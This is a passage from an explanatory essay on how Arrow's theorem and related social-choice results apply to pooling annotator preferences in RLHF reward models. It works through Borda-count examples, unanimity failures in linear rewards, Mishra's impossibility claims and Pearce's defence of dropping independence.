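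Bradley-Terry choices identify each person's utility only up to a multiplier and constant that can differ between people, which puts them in the second row. A developer who thinks noise has no bearing on welfare therefore can't escape Arrow's theorem by learning that Ann picks A 95% of the time rather than just that she prefers A.

In 1952, soon after Arrow's theorem appeared, Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz proposed using just noticeable differences to reach the third row. They supposed that each person can distinguish only a finite number of levels of preference, and assumed that moving one person up one level matters as much as moving anyone else up one level. They concluded that society should add up the levels. Argenziano and Gilboa later derived the same equal weighting from their Consistency axiom. Arrow discussed Goodman and Markowitz's proposal in the 1963 edition of his book *Social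 Choice and Individual Values*, but he kept the independence condition.

If people choose without error, counting levels conflicts with independence. Someone who always picks A over B shows only that at least one level separates them. To find out whether it is one level or ten, an observer has to offer options that lie between A and B, so the ranking of A against B then depends on choices involving those other options. Choice percentages avoid this difficulty because, under the Bradley-Terry model, an observer can infer the size of the gap from choices between A and B alone.

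### How pooling breaks independence

Suppose three annotators rank A first, B second and C third, and two rank B first, C second and A third. They make no errors, and the developer compares all pairs equally often. The pooled reward then ranks responses by Borda count, so B comes first with 7 points, ahead of A with 6 and C with 2. If the developer removes C and trains again, A beats B by three to two.

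Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the same pattern to show that RLHF violates independence. Arrow's own condition concerns a slightly different change, in which the list of responses stays the same and only opinions of C change. Suppose the two annotators who rank B first decide that C is worse than A, so their ranking becomes B, A, C. A now gets 8 points and B still gets 7, so A overtakes B even though none of the five annotators has changed how they rank A against B.

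The result also depends on how often C appears in the data. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently and C makes up a share c of the draws. The difference between the Borda scores of A and B is then

0.1 × (1 − c) − 0.4 × c.

The first term comes from A's narrow majority over B. The second comes from C, which loses to B every time but to A only 60% of the time. A scores higher than B if C makes up less than a fifth of the draws, and lower if C makes up more. A developer could therefore accidentally reverse the ranking by changing the settings of the model that generates responses.

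The pooled reward meets the other conditions as long as each response can have its own score. Scores are numbers, so the ranking is always transitive, and no annotator dictates it. Unanimity also holds because, if everyone prefers A to B, anyone who prefers B to C also prefers A to C. A therefore does at least as well as B against every other response and beats B directly. Pooling escapes Arrow's theorem by giving up independence.

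### Luce's condition of the same name

The Bradley-Terry model has a property called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 for a single person choosing from lists of different lengths. It requires the odds of picking A rather than B to stay the same whatever else is on the list. Because Arrow's condition has the same name, a reward model can seem to satisfy it.

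The fitted scores in the example are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. With these scores, the predicted odds of choosing B over A are e^(1.55 − 1.24), or about 1.4 to 1, whether or not C is on the list, so Luce's condition holds. But when the developer removes C from the training data and refits the scores, the odds become 3 to 2 in favour of A. Luce's condition concerns predictions from fixed scores, while Arrow's concerns how people's preferences determine the scores.

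The same difference appears in the trained chatbot. At the idealised optimum that Halpern and colleagues describe, blocking C after training leaves the ratio of A's probability to B's unchanged, but removing C before training can reverse which of the two is more probable.

### Whether adding up separate fits is an escape

Suppose the developer instead fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each annotator and adds up the scores. If the model describes every annotator correctly, the total gap between A and B is the sum of the annotators' log-odds for that pair, so choices involving C don't affect it. For example, if three annotators pick A 70% of the time and two pick B 95% of the time, B wins by 3.35 in summed log-odds.

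This rule also respects unanimity, because if every annotator usually picks A, every term is positive. It has no dictator, since the others can outweigh anyone whose log-odds are finite, and the totals always form a ranking. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the rule uses how often people choose each response as well as which one they prefer. But it needs a restricted domain, because the traveller who hesitated between Paris and Rome has no Bradley-Terry scores to add, and someone who never errs has infinite log-odds.

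In Sen's framework, this rule is one of Roberts's weighted sums. It adds up u_i / s_i, so each person's weight is the inverse of their noise scale. If Ben is tired when he labels, the rule can switch from B to A even though neither person's gain or loss has changed.

Someone who accepts Edgeworth's unit will say that this description begs the question. On their view, there is no common unit apart from noise, so a change in Ben's noise relative to his utilities is a change in how much he has at stake, and the rule does escape Arrow's theorem. A sceptic will say that the group ranking now depends on how well Ben slept. Arrow's independence condition doesn't exclude this, because Ben's sleep isn't a third alternative, but his sleep is just as irrelevant to which response is better for Ann and Ben. On the sceptic's view, the problem is hidden in the weights, since other positive weights would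 also satisfy Arrow's conditions and could favour B.

The rule also depends on annotators continuing to make mistakes. If they stopped, the developer would have only their rankings, and Arrow's theorem would apply to any general rule for combining them.

### When pooling loses unanimity as well

Real reward models can't set each response's score independently, because all the scores depend on the same parameters. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that this can make the pooled reward violate unanimity too. They studied linear rewards, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Their theorem covers Bradley-Terry training and a broad family of similar methods. For each method, there are sets of responses and annotators where every annotator prefers one response to another but the fitted reward ranks the two the other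 way round.

This version of their example uses invented features. Response A has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, B has 1 of each, and C has neither. Three quarters of the annotators value a unit of warmth twice as much as a unit of detail, so they rank A, B, C. The rest care only about having less detail, so they rank C, B, A. The best fit gives detail a weight of 0.76 and warmth a weight of zero, which puts B's score exactly halfway between the other two.

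Suppose the data also include a close copy of each response, and the copy of C has 0.01 less detail and 0.01 more warmth than C. The majority prefers this copy because it is warmer, and the minority because it is less detailed. The copies are so similar to the originals that they hardly change the fit, so the reward still increases with detail and barely depends on warmth. It is therefore lower for the copy than for C, although every annotator prefers the copy.

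Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use the analogy of a limited budget to explain why a trained reward can contradict a unanimous preference. When annotators disagree, large weights increase the total penalty because they make the reward confidently wrong about somebody's choices. Training therefore limits the weights and uses them to fit comparisons that are common or that involve large differences in features. A unanimous preference between two nearly identical responses has little effect on the total penalty, so training can leave it violated.

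Adding up separate fits avoids this failure. If each annotator's own weights rank the copy above C, any sum of those weights with positive multipliers does too. Training on majority labels doesn't avoid it, even though it favours the majority's choice when scores are free. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that looks only at which response wins each majority vote must violate unanimity for some annotators. Their own repair starts from the Copeland ranking and fills the places in order. It gives a response the next place only if some linear reward could produce the resulting order without contradicting a unanimous preference. (The published proof of the original failure contains an incorrect value, which Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, say can be corrected.)

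Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably limited parameters. They recover unanimity for linear rewards by changing the data instead, so that the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and the two responses are the same distance apart in every pair. Even then, the reward can contradict a ranking that matches the majority preference on every pair.

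These theorems show that bad cases exist, but they don't show that such cases are common. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that a large group of annotators will rarely agree unanimously. They think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could then get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

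Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a linear reward is from satisfying the conditions. They add a correction to each response's linear score and look for the smallest total correction that restores unanimity and, as far as cycles permit, agreement with majorities. A new response has no correction, so its score comes only from the linear part. They therefore also propose a method that reduces the linear part's own violations. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, this method produced 16% fewer violations than ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

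Flexibility can also make some disagreements harder to fit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives an example in which two thirds of pooled choices favour the first response over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Each majority has log-odds of 0.69, which add up to 2.08 around the cycle. The gaps between any set of scores add up to zero around a cycle, so no reward fits all three majorities. A model too coarse to distinguish two of the responses has to give them the same score, which hides the cycle. The cycle shows up when a finer model distinguishes all three responses, but the model still can't reproduce it. In the paper's tests on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, an intermediate level of detail often gave the best fit.

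### Claims that alignment by human feedback is impossible

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, uses Arrow's theorem to argue that no unique voting rule can align AI systems democratically. He also makes a stronger claim, based on a theorem by Sen, that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible.

In Mishra's example, 30% of people rank three options A > B > C, 45% rank them B > C > A, and 25% rank them C > A > B. B wins if we count only first choices. But if we eliminate C, which has the fewest first choices, and count its supporters' next choices, A beats B by 55% to 45%, so reasonable rules can disagree. A developer can still choose between them, but Arrow's theorem shows that whichever rule the developer chooses will violate one of the theorem's conditions for some possible set of rankings. Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rule, which would at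 least let others see which condition they gave up.

Sen's other theorem, from 1970, is that no rule can handle all possible preferences, respect unanimity and let at least two people each decide a private matter, such as the colour of their own walls. Mishra applies it to three statements about a political party, one accusing it of fascism, one denying this and one neutral. One annotator ranks them neutral, accusation, denial, and the other ranks them denial, neutral, accusation.

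In Mishra's account, respecting individual preferences ranks denial above neutral and neutral above accusation. But this ranking is consistent, and it agrees with the only preference the annotators share, neutral over accusation. We get a contradiction if the first annotator decides between accusation and denial, and the second between denial and neutral. Accusation then beats denial, denial beats neutral, and neutral beats accusation by unanimity.

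It is unclear why either annotator should have such a right over a statement the chatbot makes to everyone. If the chatbot can answer each user separately, it can follow a user's private preference about tone without imposing that tone on others. Mishra himself recommends models aligned with particular groups of users. Sen's theorem is a good reason not to settle private matters with one pooled reward, but it doesn't rule out settling shared matters acceptably that way. Dai and Fleisig similarly call it naive to think that impossibility theorems make a democracy based on direct public input untenable.

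Samuelson also replied to Arrow that a society has only one set of individual preferences at a time, so it doesn't matter how its rule would treat other sets. This reply is weaker for reward models because a developer applies the same training method to many thousands of prompts, and people's rankings differ from one prompt to the next. A conflict that might never arise in a single society is therefore likely to occur somewhere in the data.

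### Whether independence asks too much

Most defenders of rules like the Borda count reject independence. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, imagines a sympathetic observer ranking options for a group. She wants to know what each option would be like for each person but learns only their rankings. She has prior beliefs about how people experience the options, updates them when she sees the rankings, and then chooses what seems best. She respects unanimous preferences and treats everyone alike. Her method therefore satisfies unrestricted domain, unanimity and non-dictatorship, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate independence. Pearce concludes that the ordinal information that independence excludes is valuable to every such observer, and he takes the theorem to show that discarding it has bad results.

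The example with five annotators shows how rankings of C could help her. Suppose she believes that each person's utilities for the three responses are independent draws, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. On average, a person's favourite then has a utility of 0.75, the middle response 0.5 and the last 0.25. The expected total is 2.75 for A, 3 for B and 1.75 for C. She chooses B, as the Borda count does, because two people put C between B and A, which suggests that the gap between their utilities for B and A is larger than the other annotators' gap.

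Arrow defended independence with the case of a candidate who dies after an election. He thought officials should delete the dead candidate from every ballot and count again, so that the result depends only on how voters ranked the survivors. Pearce replies that voters' rankings of the dead candidate are still informative. If C becomes unavailable, the observer still knows that two people ranked it between B and A, so she still prefers B.

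This argument supports using C only if its place in the rankings is good evidence about the size of the gaps. Sen was cautious about this, because many options can fit into a small interval of utility and a large interval may be empty. In reward modelling, the number of responses between A and B depends partly on what the language model tends to write. An observer who knew that C was one of ten paraphrases would discount the other nine, but ordinary training counts them all. Pearce's observer has to violate independence somewhere, but that doesn't justify the particular way pooling violates it.

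Her calculation also compares people, because it assumes that everyone's utilities come from the same distribution on the same scale. According to Pearce, Arrow had objected to comparing people by their rankings, and Clifford Hildreth replied in 1953 that any non-dictatorial rule already makes such comparisons whenever it puts some people's preferences ahead of others'.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prefer to keep a version of independence and let the rule return probabilities. They cite Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt's 2020 proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule of this kind to satisfy the main requirements of Arrow's theorem. In the example with five annotators, the maximal lottery always picks A, with or without C. For Ana, Bob and Carla, the group's comparison of any two lotteries depends only on the colours in them, but how often the chatbot says red rather than blue still depends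 on whether green is available. Red's probability rises from a third to one without green, because two of the three prefer red to blue.

Choice percentages change how much an observer needs the information that independence excludes. If she knew how often each annotator picks A over B, and their noise scales in a common unit, she could calculate everyone's gain or loss under the Bradley-Terry model without any information about C. Without the noise scales, she might check how consistently Ben answers other questions to see whether he was tired when he chose between A and B, but Arrow's condition would exclude that information too.
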